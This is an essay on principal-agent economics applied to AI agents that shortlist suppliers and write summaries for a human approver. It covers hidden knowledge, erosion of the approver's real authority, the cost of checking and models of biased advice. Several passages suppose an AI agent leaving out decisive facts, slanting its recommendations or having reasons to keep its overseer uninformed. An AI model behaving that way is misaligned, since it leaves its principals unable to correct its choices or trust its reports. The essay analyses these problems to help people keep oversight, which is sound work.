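# Principal-agent problems in AI-assisted decisions: when the AI agent holds the knowledge the principal needs

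## Principals, agents and the steps of a decision

A principal-agent problem arises when one party relies on another to act for them and cannot easily find out what the other did or knew. Patients rely on doctors in this way, as shareholders do on managers and landlords on tenant farmers. Economists call the party who does the work the agent and the party who bears its results the principal. The theory dates from the early 1970s, when Stephen Ross and Barry Mitnick developed versions of it largely independently, Ross from economics and Mitnick from the study of institutions (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025, *Agency Theory*).

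An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps. It is usually built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and it can search, read, compare and draft. The person using it often keeps the decision for herself and approves what the system has prepared.

A finance chief needs a new packaging supplier and asks an AI agent to find one. The agent searches 200 suppliers and shows her three, with a one-page summary that recommends one of them. She reads the page, asks a question or two and approves the recommendation. Throughout, she keeps the right to reject all three, ask for more names or order a new search. The question is when that right stops giving her control over what she buys.

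### Who counts as principal and agent

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) studies what happens to a company when its manager sells part of it to outsiders. It gives an influential definition of an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another person to perform a service for them, which involves "delegating some decision making authority to the agent".

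The supplier search fits this definition awkwardly in two places. An AI system is not a person and signs no contract; the finance chief's company has its contract with a vendor. She has also kept the final choice. On this second point the fit is better than it looks, however, because an agent that reduces 200 suppliers to three has already made 197 decisions on her behalf. As for the contract, Ross had offered a wider definition in 1973, under which an agent is anyone who acts for, or as the representative of, a principal in some domain of decisions. Jensen and Meckling themselves thought that the costs of agency arise wherever people cooperate, and gave the joint writing of their own paper as an example. (Whether an AI system has interests that could pull against the principal's is a separate dispute.)

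### What the finance chief cannot see

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided principal-agent problems into two kinds. In a problem of hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, and cannot work it out from the result because chance also affects the result. Arrow's typical case is effort, as when a patient cannot check whether her doctor was as diligent as he could have been. In a problem of hidden knowledge, which Arrow also calls hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, and acts on it. The principal may see the action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one. For an AI agent, "knowledge" need only mean information that the system has read or produced and can use.

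The supplier search contains both problems. How thoroughly the agent searched is hidden action. It may have read all 200 websites, or it may have ranked most of the firms from a directory entry, and a late delivery six months afterwards will not settle the matter, since good suppliers sometimes deliver late too. What the agent found is hidden knowledge. Specifically, the finance chief cannot see:

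- The 197 suppliers that the agent left out. She can turn down the three in front of her, but she cannot pick a firm whose name never reached her.
- The criteria that the agent used. She asked for a supplier that was "reliable and reasonably priced", and the agent had to turn those words into a rule. A rule that required a published price list, say, would drop every firm that quotes on request. She could have spelled out her criteria in advance, but, as Arrow observes of contracts in general, terms that depend on many variables are costly to state, to understand and to verify.
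- The sources that the agent discarded. If it found one favourable and one damning review of the recommended firm and used only the favourable one, every sentence of the summary could be true and the whole could still mislead her.

The point at which the agent comes to know more than the principal also matters. *Moral Hazard*, a textbook chapter (Rasmusen, 2005), treats the agent as the better-informed player and separates knowledge that the agent holds before the contract from knowledge that it acquires afterwards. A buyer of AI systems faces the first kind of asymmetry when she cannot judge how capable a product is. The search through 200 suppliers is an example of the second. Neither the finance chief nor the agent had compared the suppliers before the search, and afterwards only the agent had. Delegating the search therefore created the information asymmetry, and choosing the agent more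 carefully would not have prevented it.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons why an AI agent's information tends to stay private. First, a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and what one agent has read there does not automatically pass to whoever supervises it. Second, its behaviour depends on numerical parameters that almost nobody can interpret, even with full access to them. Third, the principal sees only selected parts of the working text the model generates before answering, its reasoning trace, or none of it, so the explanation she gets is typically written afterwards. This is a position paper, which argues these points but does not measure them. It also acknowledges that a principal can obtain much of the intermediate material, such as records of the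 tools an agent used. Checking that material takes time, however. If the finance chief had a full file on each supplier and spent 15 minutes on each, she would need 50 hours and would have done most of the job she delegated.

A principal-agent problem can arise without a conflict of interest. Jensen and Meckling assumed that both parties pursue their own advantage, and inferred that the agent will not always serve the principal. But LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that in economic theory conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. When both sides have the same information, the principal can in theory write a contract that brings even a self-interested agent into line. When their information differs, an agent with exactly the principal's aims can still do something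 she does not want. Suppose the recommended supplier once sued the finance chief's company under a former name, which she has since forgotten. The agent found the old name but left it out of the summary as a minor detail. She would have rejected the supplier at once if she had seen that name, even though no one acted against her interests.

### What the gap costs

Jensen and Meckling's own case was a manager who owns a whole company and then sells 5 per cent of it. Each dollar of the company's money that he then spends on his own comfort costs him only 95 cents, so he spends more. The outside shareholders expect this and pay less for their shares. Most of the formal analysis concerns such perquisites, but Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict was probably that the manager puts less effort into searching for profitable new ventures as his stake shrinks. A shareholder who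 visits the office can see an expensive carpet but not a venture that the manager never looked for. The finance chief is in much the same position as that shareholder with regard to the 197 suppliers.

They define agency costs as the sum of three items. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to observe and restrain the agent, including spending on budgets, operating rules and pay schemes as well as inspection. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that she will be compensated if it does. A manager might pay for an outside audit or accept contractual limits on his decisions, which are costly because they also stop him from taking good opportunities. An AI system has no money to spend, so in the supplier case the bonding would fall to the vendor. Residual loss is the value the principal still loses, despite monitoring and bonding,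 because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for her.

Some invented figures, in thousands of dollars, show how the three items trade off. Suppose the finance chief pays a member of staff 8 to repeat part of the search and telephone some of the omitted firms, and the vendor spends 3 on an independent audit of its product. The finance chief still ends up with a contract that costs 10 more than the best one available, so agency costs are 8 + 3 + 10 = 21. She then decides that the agent is good enough to need less checking and cuts monitoring to 2. With fewer omissions caught, residual loss rises to 20. The total is now 2 + 3 + 20 = 25, which is 4 higher than before because the extra loss of 10 exceeds the 6 she saved on monitoring.

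More monitoring is not always better, though. In Jensen and Meckling's model the value of the company to its owners is

V = V̄ − F(M, α) − M,

where V̄ is what the company would be worth if the manager took nothing for himself, M is spending on monitoring, α is the share that the manager still owns, and F is the amount he takes. They assume that F falls as M rises, but by less each time. Value therefore peaks at the point where one more dollar of monitoring reduces F by exactly one dollar. If the finance chief went from 8 to 14 and brought residual loss down only from 10 to 7, her total would be 24, which is again worse than 21.

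Some residual loss is therefore normal. Jensen and Meckling call agency costs an unavoidable result of the relationship, wasteful only by comparison with an imaginary world in which obedience is free. Even at a cost of 25, the finance chief may be better off than if she had done the whole search herself. But she should worry that some of these costs are harder to observe than others. Her accounts show the 6 she saved on monitoring but not the extra 10, because that is the difference between the contract she signed and one she never heard of. So a principal who relies on the figures she can see will tend to cut monitoring too far.

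### Four steps, and who takes them

So far we have treated the decision as a single act, the approval. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps. In the supplier case, the steps are as follows.

| Step | What it covers | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating proposals | The AI agent searches 200 suppliers and proposes three |
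| Ratification | Choosing which proposals to carry out | The finance chief approves one, relying on the agent's summary |
| Implementation | Carrying out the approved proposal | Her staff, or the agent itself, place the order |
| Monitoring | Measuring the performance of those who decide, and rewarding them | She reviews deliveries and invoices from the supplier she chose |

They group initiation and implementation together as decision management, and ratification and monitoring as decision control. They hypothesise that organisations give management and control to different people whenever those who manage decisions do not bear most of the gains and losses. If a manager could approve his own proposals for using other people's money, little would stop him from serving himself.

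In a large organisation, those who bear the losses do not take all four steps themselves because the specific knowledge they would need is scattered among many people. Specific knowledge is knowledge that is hard to transfer to another person in a form she can act on. It is easier to let the engineer who understands a machine propose its replacement than to teach the board enough engineering to propose it. Separating proposal from approval lets the organisation use what the engineer knows without giving him the final say. Small firms can do without this separation when one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge. Those people may as well both propose and approve, and the usual safeguard is that they also own the business and bear the losses from their own mistakes.

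Fama and Jensen support this by comparing large corporations, professional partnerships, mutual funds, universities and churches, where they find much the same division of steps. Their argument is about which forms of organisation survive, and they do not measure whether decisions turn out better when the steps are separated.

Fama and Jensen's account is most useful for the supplier case when it explains where the people who ratify decisions get their information. A corporate board includes several senior managers, who can report on one another's proposals, and it hears from lower-level managers about the performance of those at the top, so it does not depend on the chief executive alone. Colleagues who work side by side easily learn a good deal about each other, and some of that knowledge reaches the people above them. University trustees are an even better comparison because most are donors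 with no special knowledge of teaching or research. They rely on reports from faculty senates and appointments committees, and on reviews by academics at other institutions. A principal can evidently ratify proposals usefully without being an expert, provided that she hears from someone other than the person who made them.

The finance chief hears only from the AI agent. Her company has formally separated the steps as Fama and Jensen would expect, with the agent initiating the decision and a responsible officer ratifying it, but the agent also supplies much of the information that ratification relies on. It chose the options, selected the facts about each and wrote the comparison. The small firm's safeguard is missing too, because the agent does not bear the loss from a bad contract. Monitoring does not solve this either, because deliveries and invoices show her how the chosen supplier performs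 but not how the other firms would have performed.

The difficulty grows when the agent passes parts of the search to other AI agents, perhaps one for each region, and those agents use further agents of their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) offers a simple formula. If each handover preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε, the probability that the intent has been lost after k handovers is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 3 per cent, this is about 14 per cent after five handovers and 26 per cent after ten. The 3 per cent is an assumption, and the formula supposes that no later agent repairs an earlier one's error, so the figures show only how quickly small losses could add up. The paper recommends at least one check against an independent source somewhere in the chain, which is close to what the university trustees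 do.

### When the right to decide is no longer control

The finance chief has what economists call formal authority, the right to decide and to overrule. They distinguish this from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. Her formal authority is easy to establish because it is written in her job description. Whether she is losing control depends on her real authority, which can change while the job description stays the same.

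Erosion of control here means a fall in the share of decisions that the principal knows enough to reverse for reasons of her own, while her formal authority stays the same. Suppose the finance chief approves 40 purchases a year. When she first uses the agent, she has recently run the purchasing department and knows the market well enough to spot a poor recommendation in 30 of the 40 cases without help from the summary. Three years later, many of the suppliers are new, the staff who used to telephone suppliers have left, and she can spot a poor recommendation in only 10 cases. The share has fallen from 75 to 25 per cent, though all 40 purchases still need her signature. She rubber-stamps the other 30, meaning that she approves them without any information of her own that could have changed her decision.

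By this definition, a principal who never understood a subject has no control to lose when she delegates it to an AI agent. Control also depends on what she is able to do, which may differ from what she does. A finance chief who approves everything may be in full control if the recommendations are good and she could have told if they were not. A count of her rejections could also fail to reveal a loss of control, because she might reject two proposals in the first year and two in the fourth, each time for a drawback that the agent's own summary mentioned.

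## How the better-informed party comes to control decisions

To decide well, an organisation needs whoever has the right to make a decision to have the relevant knowledge. It can pass the knowledge to that person, or give the right to decide to someone who already has the knowledge. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) explains much of how firms are organised in terms of the costs of these two options.

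General knowledge, such as a price, is easy to pass on, unlike specific knowledge. Most knowledge falls between the two. Jensen and Meckling build on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would decide badly because they could not know local circumstances, such as which freighter was sailing half empty. Knowing the total unused cargo space would not help them, because the total would not show where and when each space was available.

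Better technology can favour either moving knowledge to the decision-maker or moving the decision to whoever has the knowledge. Jensen and Meckling describe Mrs. Fields' Cookies, whose headquarters obtained such detailed and timely information about its shops that it could direct them almost hour by hour. At the retailer J.C. Penney, closed-circuit television allowed buyers in New York to show goods to store managers, who knew local tastes, so the company let the managers do much of the purchasing.

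Moving the decision right creates two problems. The rights-assignment problem is deciding who should exercise each right, and the control problem is making sure that person uses it for the organisation's ends and not her own. Markets deal with both because owners can sell their rights. The person who can make best use of a machine will usually pay the most for it, and she then bears the gain or loss from how she runs it. An employee cannot sell the machine she operates and keep the money, so a firm has to assign rights by rule, measure performance and reward it. An AI agent cannot buy a decision right or profit from its value either, so a company that uses one faces both problems.

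Moving a decision down a level in the hierarchy brings it closer to someone who knows the facts, which reduces the cost of poor information. It also raises agency costs, because that person's aims differ from the chief executive's. According to Jensen and Meckling, the right to decide belongs at the level where moving it down one more level would raise agency costs by as much as it cut the cost of poor information. Even there, the organisation will make some bad decisions because of poor information and others because of differing aims.

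### What is costly to move between a person and an AI agent

Jensen and Meckling trace the difficulty of transferring knowledge to the human brain's limited capacity to take in, store and pass it on. An AI agent has different limits, so the difficulty of transferring knowledge between a person and an AI depends on the direction.

The finance chief's reading time is the main limit on what the agent can pass on to her. Reading the files on all 200 suppliers would take her 50 hours. The agent can easily give her prices and delivery times, but it may be harder to convey why one firm came fortieth if the reason rests on thirty small facts in that firm's file.

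In the other direction, the finance chief can easily send the agent anything she has in writing, including budgets, specifications and ten years of invoices. Knowledge that nobody has written down is harder to pass on. Jensen and Meckling count people's preferences as specific knowledge, and she may not know how much lateness she would accept for a 5 per cent saving until she sees two real offers. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) add in their preprint *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that a principal who recognises good work on sight may still be unable to say what makes it good.

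Local facts are also hard to pass on because the principal may not know in advance which of thousands will matter. Suppose her warehouse has a low gate that keeps out the largest lorries. She could tell the agent this in ten seconds, but she may not realise it matters until the first delivery fails. Jensen and Meckling therefore argue that the relevant cost is that of passing on the whole body of knowledge to which the fact belongs, most of which nobody will ever use.

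Letting the agent choose the supplier would thus leave the decision to a party that does not share the principal's aims or know her local facts, and transferring all the agent's knowledge to her would take more effort than the search is worth. Her company instead leaves the decision with her and gives her a one-page summary.

### A model of formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal and an agent who face at least three possible projects, which look identical at the start. The principal's best project would bring her a profit of B. The agent's best project, which may be the same one, would bring him a private benefit of b, such as better career prospects or easier work. At least one project is bad enough for each of them that neither would pick blindly. Doing nothing brings each of them zero.

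The model then runs in three steps when the principal has kept formal authority:

1. Both parties try to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. Success reveals every payoff and failure reveals none. Each party chooses how hard to try, and each further increase in the probability costs more effort than the last.
2. The agent, if he has learned the payoffs, recommends the project that he likes best.
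3. The principal chooses.

If the principal has learned the payoffs, she takes her own favourite and gains B, whatever the agent recommended. If only the agent has learned them, she gets his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the congruence between them. She accepts his proposal because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice would be worse. If neither has learned anything, she does nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

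EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of learning.

The agent has real authority whenever he knows the payoffs and the principal does not, which happens in a share (1 − E)e of decisions. In these cases she keeps the right to overrule him but has no reason to use it.

How hard the principal tries to learn depends on how much she would gain from being informed. She gets B if she is informed and can expect eαB if she is not, so she raises her effort E until the marginal cost of learning equals the difference, (1 − αe)B. This difference is smaller when the agent is better informed (higher e) or its interests are closer to hers (higher α), so she learns less.

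In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent also chooses how hard he tries to learn. He gains from learning only if the principal has not learned too, so he tries harder when she interferes less. The main trade-off in their paper is that a principal who gives up some control gets more initiative from the agent. If she also hands over formal authority, she tries less, and he tries harder still because she can no longer overrule him. They conclude that the principal should keep the right to decide on matters she already knows very well, where the agent's initiative adds little.

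### An example of erosion

Expecting to get its way probably does not make an AI agent search harder. How much it finds out depends more on how the vendor built it and how much computing the user pays for. The following example therefore simplifies the original model by treating e as fixed.

Suppose the best supplier is worth B = 100 to the finance chief, in thousands of dollars, and learning costs her 50E². The marginal cost is 100E. Setting this equal to 100(1 − αe) gives E = 1 − αe. The table shows four cases.

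| Case | Congruence she believes in | True congruence | e | E | Share the agent decides | Her net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 49% | 65 |
| Improved agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 88% | 90 |
| Overrated agent | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 88% | 54 |
| The same agent, rated correctly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 49% | 62 |

E is the share of decisions she knows enough to reverse, so a lower E means she has less control. When the improved agent replaces the early one, E falls from 0.46 to 0.11. She still signs all 40 purchases a year, but the number on which she has an independent view drops from about 18 to about 4.

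### When deference is rational and when it does harm

With the improved agent, the finance chief has given up most of her control and is 25 better off. Further checking would have cost her more than it gained. In the model she has no reason to regret this, since control matters only for the better choices it allows. Someone who values making decisions for its own sake, or who has to justify them to others, would keep more control.

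With the overrated agent she checks just as little, because she believes the congruence is 0.9. She expects a payoff of about 90 but gets 54. Part of the shortfall comes from having a worse agent than she thought. If she had known the true congruence was 0.5, she would have checked about half of her purchases and netted 62, so her mistaken trust lowers her payoff by about 8.

In this example, the loss from misjudging an agent is 50 times the square of the error in E, so small misjudgements matter little. If the finance chief believed the congruence was 0.9 when it was 0.8, she would lose about 0.5. The loss depends only on the size of the error, not its direction. If she believed 0.5 when the truth was 0.9, she would lose 8 by checking too much, the same as if the numbers were reversed. The model therefore gives no general reason to prefer more checking to less.

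However, misplaced trust probably lasts longer than misplaced distrust. This goes beyond the model, in which both parties know the congruence from the start. The distrustful finance chief learns the payoffs in about 20 of her 40 purchases a year and can see that the agent usually recommended what she would have chosen. The trusting one can make this comparison only about four times a year, so she may take years to discover that half of the recommendations are poor.

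A principal can also lose control without misjudging anyone, because her cost of learning has risen. Suppose the finance chief still has the early agent, but the staff who knew the market have left and her cost of learning doubles to 100E². She now does best to check less, reducing E from 0.46 to 0.23, but her net payoff still falls from 65 to 59. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a human subordinate who expects less interference works harder, which may offset some of the principal's loss. The finance chief doesn't get this benefit because her agent's e is fixed.

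A fall in E can therefore accompany a gain of 25 or a loss of 6. To tell which, one would need to know what her trust is based on and whether finding things out has become harder for her.

A principal who has learned nothing can still withhold approval. Aghion and Tirole mention a variant in which one of the plausible projects would lose her money, so she can refuse to sign until the agent produces evidence that he isn't proposing that one. The finance chief, for example, could ask for the supplier's audited accounts. This works only if she can verify the evidence, so a statement in the summary that the supplier is solvent would not be enough.

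Another response is to adjust the agent's influence as evidence about it comes in. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) proposes acting on a weighted mixture of the AI's recommendation and a reference recommendation from an independently validated process, with the AI's weight rising or falling with the evidence. In simulations, this did better than simpler rules when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high, but a rule that only moved towards the reference did better when quality stayed poor. Dixon tested the method on synthetic cases and historical market data. It suits a portfolio better than a supplier contract, where the finance chief has no second recommendation to compare with the agent's.

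### Overload, urgency and several superiors

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority while the superior keeps formal authority. The most relevant to AI agents is overload. Suppose the finance chief uses four agents like the early one, each for a different kind of purchase, and her cost of learning depends on her total effort. Her best E for each kind then falls to about 0.12, a quarter of its value with one agent, and the agents decide about 80 per cent of cases. Her total net payoff is 227, compared with 65 from a single agent, so she is better off using all four.

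In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior stops adding subordinates only because each one has a fixed cost, such as a minimum wage bill. Without that cost, she would choose an infinite number. An additional AI agent costs much less than an additional employee, so by this reasoning companies will tend to add agents until each gets very little attention. Aghion and Tirole also find that some overload is good for a firm, because a busy superior cannot interfere much and her subordinates therefore show more initiative. The firm loses this benefit if an AI agent's effort does not depend on the superior's effort.

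Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the principal can start investigating only when the proposal arrives, and each week of delay costs her a week of profit. She should then sign at once if the contract's useful life is short enough. If she starts with a 10 per cent chance per week of learning the payoffs, and we ignore interest, the longest contract she should sign at once is 15 weeks at a congruence of 0.6 and 90 weeks at 0.9. At 0.9, she would therefore sign even a one-year contract without investigating. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved, by which time they usually have to approve it.

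Having several superiors can weaken or strengthen the agent's control over decisions. If two equal partners share the profit from the purchase, each gains only half as much from checking and hopes the other will do it. With the early agent and the same cost function for each partner, the chance that at least one of them knows the payoffs is 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for a sole owner. If a little checking were cheap and a lot prohibitively expensive, two partners would be more likely than a sole owner to know the payoffs. Superiors whose aims differ may veto more of the agent's proposals, or the agent may play them off against each other.

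A subordinate may also have reasons to keep his superior uninformed. In the model, he will help her investigate only if the share of his private benefit he would get from her favourite project is larger than e. An agent who knows almost everything will seldom meet this condition. The result is relevant to an AI agent only if the system has a private benefit to protect.

Aghion and Tirole support these results with examples from business history but do not test them statistically. They acknowledge that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but the count would miss proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. They also suggest looking at whom people in the organisation try to win over.

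### When the person who checks is an employee

The finance chief in these examples pays for her own checking and keeps the gains. In practice she is an employee, and the company bears most of the loss when she checks too little. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to this situation. The company is now the principal, and the finance chief is its agent, whose aims partly differ from the company's. The AI works for the company and, with probability q (E in the paper, renamed because E is used above), finds the company's best option at no further cost.

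The company has to decide whether the AI or the finance chief gets the final say. If the AI has it, her research matters only when the AI finds nothing, so her reward for effort is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability that the AI finds something. If she has the final say, she can always use what she learns, so she works harder. Her effort still falls as q rises, because she can fall back on the AI's suggestion. Athey and colleagues compare this drop in effort to falling asleep at the wheel.

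Improving the AI can make the company worse off because the human agent puts in less effort. In the simplest version of the model, the AI has the final say, and her effort falls one for one as q, the AI's probability of success, rises. If her favourite option is worth 80 to the company and the company's own favourite is worth 100, the company gets 80 without an AI, because she makes full effort. With an AI that succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time, it gets only 69. Its payoff returns to 80 when q reaches 75 per cent and rises to 91 when q is 90 per cent.

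Who should have the final say also depends on q. If the finance chief gets half as much private benefit from the company's favourite as from her own, then on these figures she should have the final say when q is below two thirds, and the AI should have it when q is above that. Once q is at least as high as the congruence between her and the company, the AI should have the final say however hard she would work. Even if she learned everything, her choices would be worth only 80 to the company.

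Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may prefer a less reliable AI to a more reliable one if employees' work is important when the AI fails and their effort depends strongly on how good the AI is. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI whose suggestions the employee dislikes so much that she does the research herself to avoid them. The company always gains from a better AI if effort responds only weakly, or if the employee's aims are far from the company's. The argument depends on how strongly effort responds, which experiments would need to measure. It also leaves out pay and other incentives, and a company that can reward careful checking directly has less reason to choose a less reliable AI.

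### The cost of rejecting a recommendation

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who has learned the payoffs always acts on what she knows, but an employee might not. If the supplier fails after the finance chief followed the AI, she can point to the recommendation, but if she overruled it, she will have to explain herself. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra personal penalty for being wrong after going against advice.

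Suppose she can stay with her current supplier, the safe choice, or switch to a new one. Staying costs the company 20 if the new supplier would have been good, and switching costs it 80 if the new supplier is bad. She should switch if the chance that it is bad is at most 20/(20 + 80), or 20 per cent. Now suppose the AI recommends staying, and she would suffer an additional 100 in blame if she switched and the new supplier was bad. Her own threshold falls to 20/(20 + 80 + 100), or 10 per cent.

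Suppose she knows the new supplier's production manager from an earlier job and, after taking the AI's advice into account, puts the risk at 15 per cent. The company's expected cost is 12 if she switches and 17 if she stays. She stays, because her own figure for switching is 27 once she counts the blame. She knows enough to reverse the recommendation but doesn't act on that knowledge, so E can overstate how much she decides.

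McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why people may be reluctant to depart from a recommendation. One is institutional, such as a doctor's fear of being sued for malpractice. The other is psychological, because people tend to feel losses more than equal gains and may treat the recommended action as the baseline for measuring losses. The institutional pressure is likely to be stronger when the advice is cautious, because if the finance chief instead rejects a supplier that the AI recommended, nobody will find out how well it would have done.

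As the personal penalty for departing from the advice grows, she follows it more often, and if the penalty is large enough she departs only when she is certain. A recommendation can then be worse than none, particularly if her private knowledge is much better than the algorithm's. Without the penalty this could not happen, because she would use whatever was helpful in the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should give the more distorting recommendation less often, and none when it is unsure. They prove that a suitable rule of this kind does at least as well as she or the algorithm would alone, if she faces no penalty when the algorithm gives no recommendation. The proof assumes that she and the company otherwise want the same thing. If she were inclined to favour a friend's firm, some pressure to follow the advice might improve her decisions.

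These results are mathematical. McLaughlin and Spiess cite evidence that fits them, including Alex Albright's study of bail hearings, in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. They do not estimate the size of the personal cost in any workplace.

### The cost of checking

The earlier example in which the finance chief's cost of learning doubled did not explain why such costs might rise. Catalini and colleagues argue that checking will become more expensive relative to the work it covers. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

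w × t / S,

where w is what an expert's time costs, t is how long it takes for the truth about the result to emerge, and S is the expert's experience. The finance chief can confirm a quoted price in a minute, but she may need two years to discover whether a supplier is reliable. An experienced buyer can often judge sooner, which is why S reduces the cost. Experience is also scarce, however. A buyer with twice the experience who charges three times as much makes checking 50 per cent more expensive.

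The company can safely delegate a task if automating it costs less than a person would and verifying the result costs no more than the company is willing to pay. Comparing quotes meets both conditions, but predicting how a supplier will behave in a shortage may meet only the first. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to delegate many such tasks anyway, because the company saves the wages at once while some of the eventual losses fall on other people.

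They also expect S to decline. People learn to judge suppliers through years of routine purchasing, so fewer will learn if AI agents take over that work. Each correction an expert makes can also become training data for the next system. Both changes would affect the finance chief as losing her knowledgeable staff did. She would check less and be worse off, even if she judged the agent correctly. They argue that using a second AI to check the first may not help much because the two could share blind spots.

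Catalini and colleagues' prediction that the gap will widen depends heavily on how they set up their model. Computing power lowers the cost of automation but does not appear in the formula for verification, because they count any check that software can perform as automated work. An agent that linked every claim in its summary to the supplier's own documents could reduce the finance chief's checking from hours to minutes. They accept that better tools for inspecting what agents do would lower the cost of verification, and that simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience. As evidence of declining expertise, they cite a fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with their argument but does not show that the remaining workers have become worse at checking.

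## How an adviser steers a choice through options and evidence

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal accepts whatever project an informed agent proposes. The finance chief also gets a summary, which she can discount if she suspects it is slanted. An adviser's ability to steer such a wary reader depends on whether she can check its claims, who draws up the options and who decides what evidence to gather.

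Economists developed the models below for human advisers who have their own aims. An AI agent can be biased without having aims if its recommendations consistently lean in one direction, perhaps because the vendor earns a commission or by an accident of training. Most of the models also assume that the adviser foresees how the principal will interpret its advice. That assumption is harder to justify for software, and some of the results change without it.

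### Advice that the principal cannot check

Suppose the finance chief has to decide what share of her packaging to order from a new supplier. As far as she knows, the right share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The agent has worked out the right share but favours new suppliers, and would always prefer her to order 5 percentage points more than that. An order that misses the right share by 10 points costs her $10,000, and the cost grows with the square of the error, so a miss of 20 points costs $40,000.

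If she believed the agent's exact figures, it would report 45 per cent when the right share was 40. She would learn to subtract 5, it would respond by adding 10, and no exact figure would stay believable. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that some information still gets through. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof and supplied a correct one. The theorem itself stands.)

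Here the agent can credibly name only three intervals: below 13.3 per cent, from 13.3 to 46.7, and above 46.7. The finance chief orders the midpoint of the interval it names, about 6.7, 30 or 73.3 per cent. Suppose the right share is 13.3 per cent, the boundary between the first two intervals. The agent would like her to order 18.3 per cent, which is 11.7 points from both 6.7 and 30, so it has no reason to prefer either report. If the right share is lower, the agent does best to name the first interval, and if it is slightly higher, the second.

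Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for a course at MIT, derives the rule for the cut-offs:

aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b,

where the a's are successive cut-offs and b is the bias. Each interval must therefore be 4b, or 20 points, wider than the one below it. Three intervals fit, with widths of about 13, 33 and 53 points. Four would need at least 0 + 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 points, and there are only 100. The advice is most precise when the right share is low, because a low figure goes against the agent's bias and is easier to believe.

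This vagueness hurts the agent too, because it would also prefer an order based on the exact figure. The three intervals are the best case, but there is always another equilibrium in which the finance chief ignores the advice and the agent has no reason to make it informative.

### Advice compared with delegation

If the agent is vague because the finance chief can adjust the order, she might do better to give up that power. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) finds that delegating beats asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The table shows the finance chief's expected loss in the packaging example, in thousands of dollars. In the last column, the agent decides but may not order more than 100 per cent minus its bias.

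| Agent's bias | She decides alone | She decides after advice | Agent decides | Agent decides, with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 83 | 16 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 20 points | 83 | 61 | 40 | 29 |
| 30 points | 83 | 83 | 90 | 54 |

With a bias of 5 points, advice removes most of the loss from ignorance, but letting the agent decide removes nearly all of it. The order is then always 5 points too large, but it reflects everything the agent knows. On the scale from 0 to 1 that economists normally use, the bias is 0.05, and the loss is 0.083 when the principal decides alone, 0.016 with advice and 0.0025 with delegation. Delegation stays better than deciding alone until the bias reaches about 29 points. Advice becomes worthless at 25 points, because the agent can no longer credibly report even which of two intervals the true value lies in.

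The cap works because she sets it in advance and doesn't revise the agent's order afterwards. Wolitzky notes that a principal who can commit to a rule can choose from more possible outcomes than one who decides after hearing the advice. Dessein finds, however, that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because an agent facing a veto proposes what an uninformed principal would approve, so its proposals reveal less. The finding counts against the common arrangement in which an AI agent proposes and a person approves, although the model leaves out other reasons for keeping a veto, such as legal responsibility or the chance that the agent is mistaken.

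All these figures assume that the agent adjusts its reports to how she interprets them. If an AI system's reports were always 5 points too high, whatever she did, she could subtract 5 and lose nothing, a better result than any in the table. But she would first have to learn the size and direction of the bias, which takes time. If she could work out after each purchase what share would have been right, with a typical error of 20 points, her estimate of the average bias after 40 purchases would have a standard error of about 3 points. She could barely distinguish a bias of 5 from none. If the vendor then released a new version, she would have to start again. And if the vendor trained that version on which recommendations customers accepted, the bias might grow to offset her correction, as in the original model.

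### When a biased adviser is still credible

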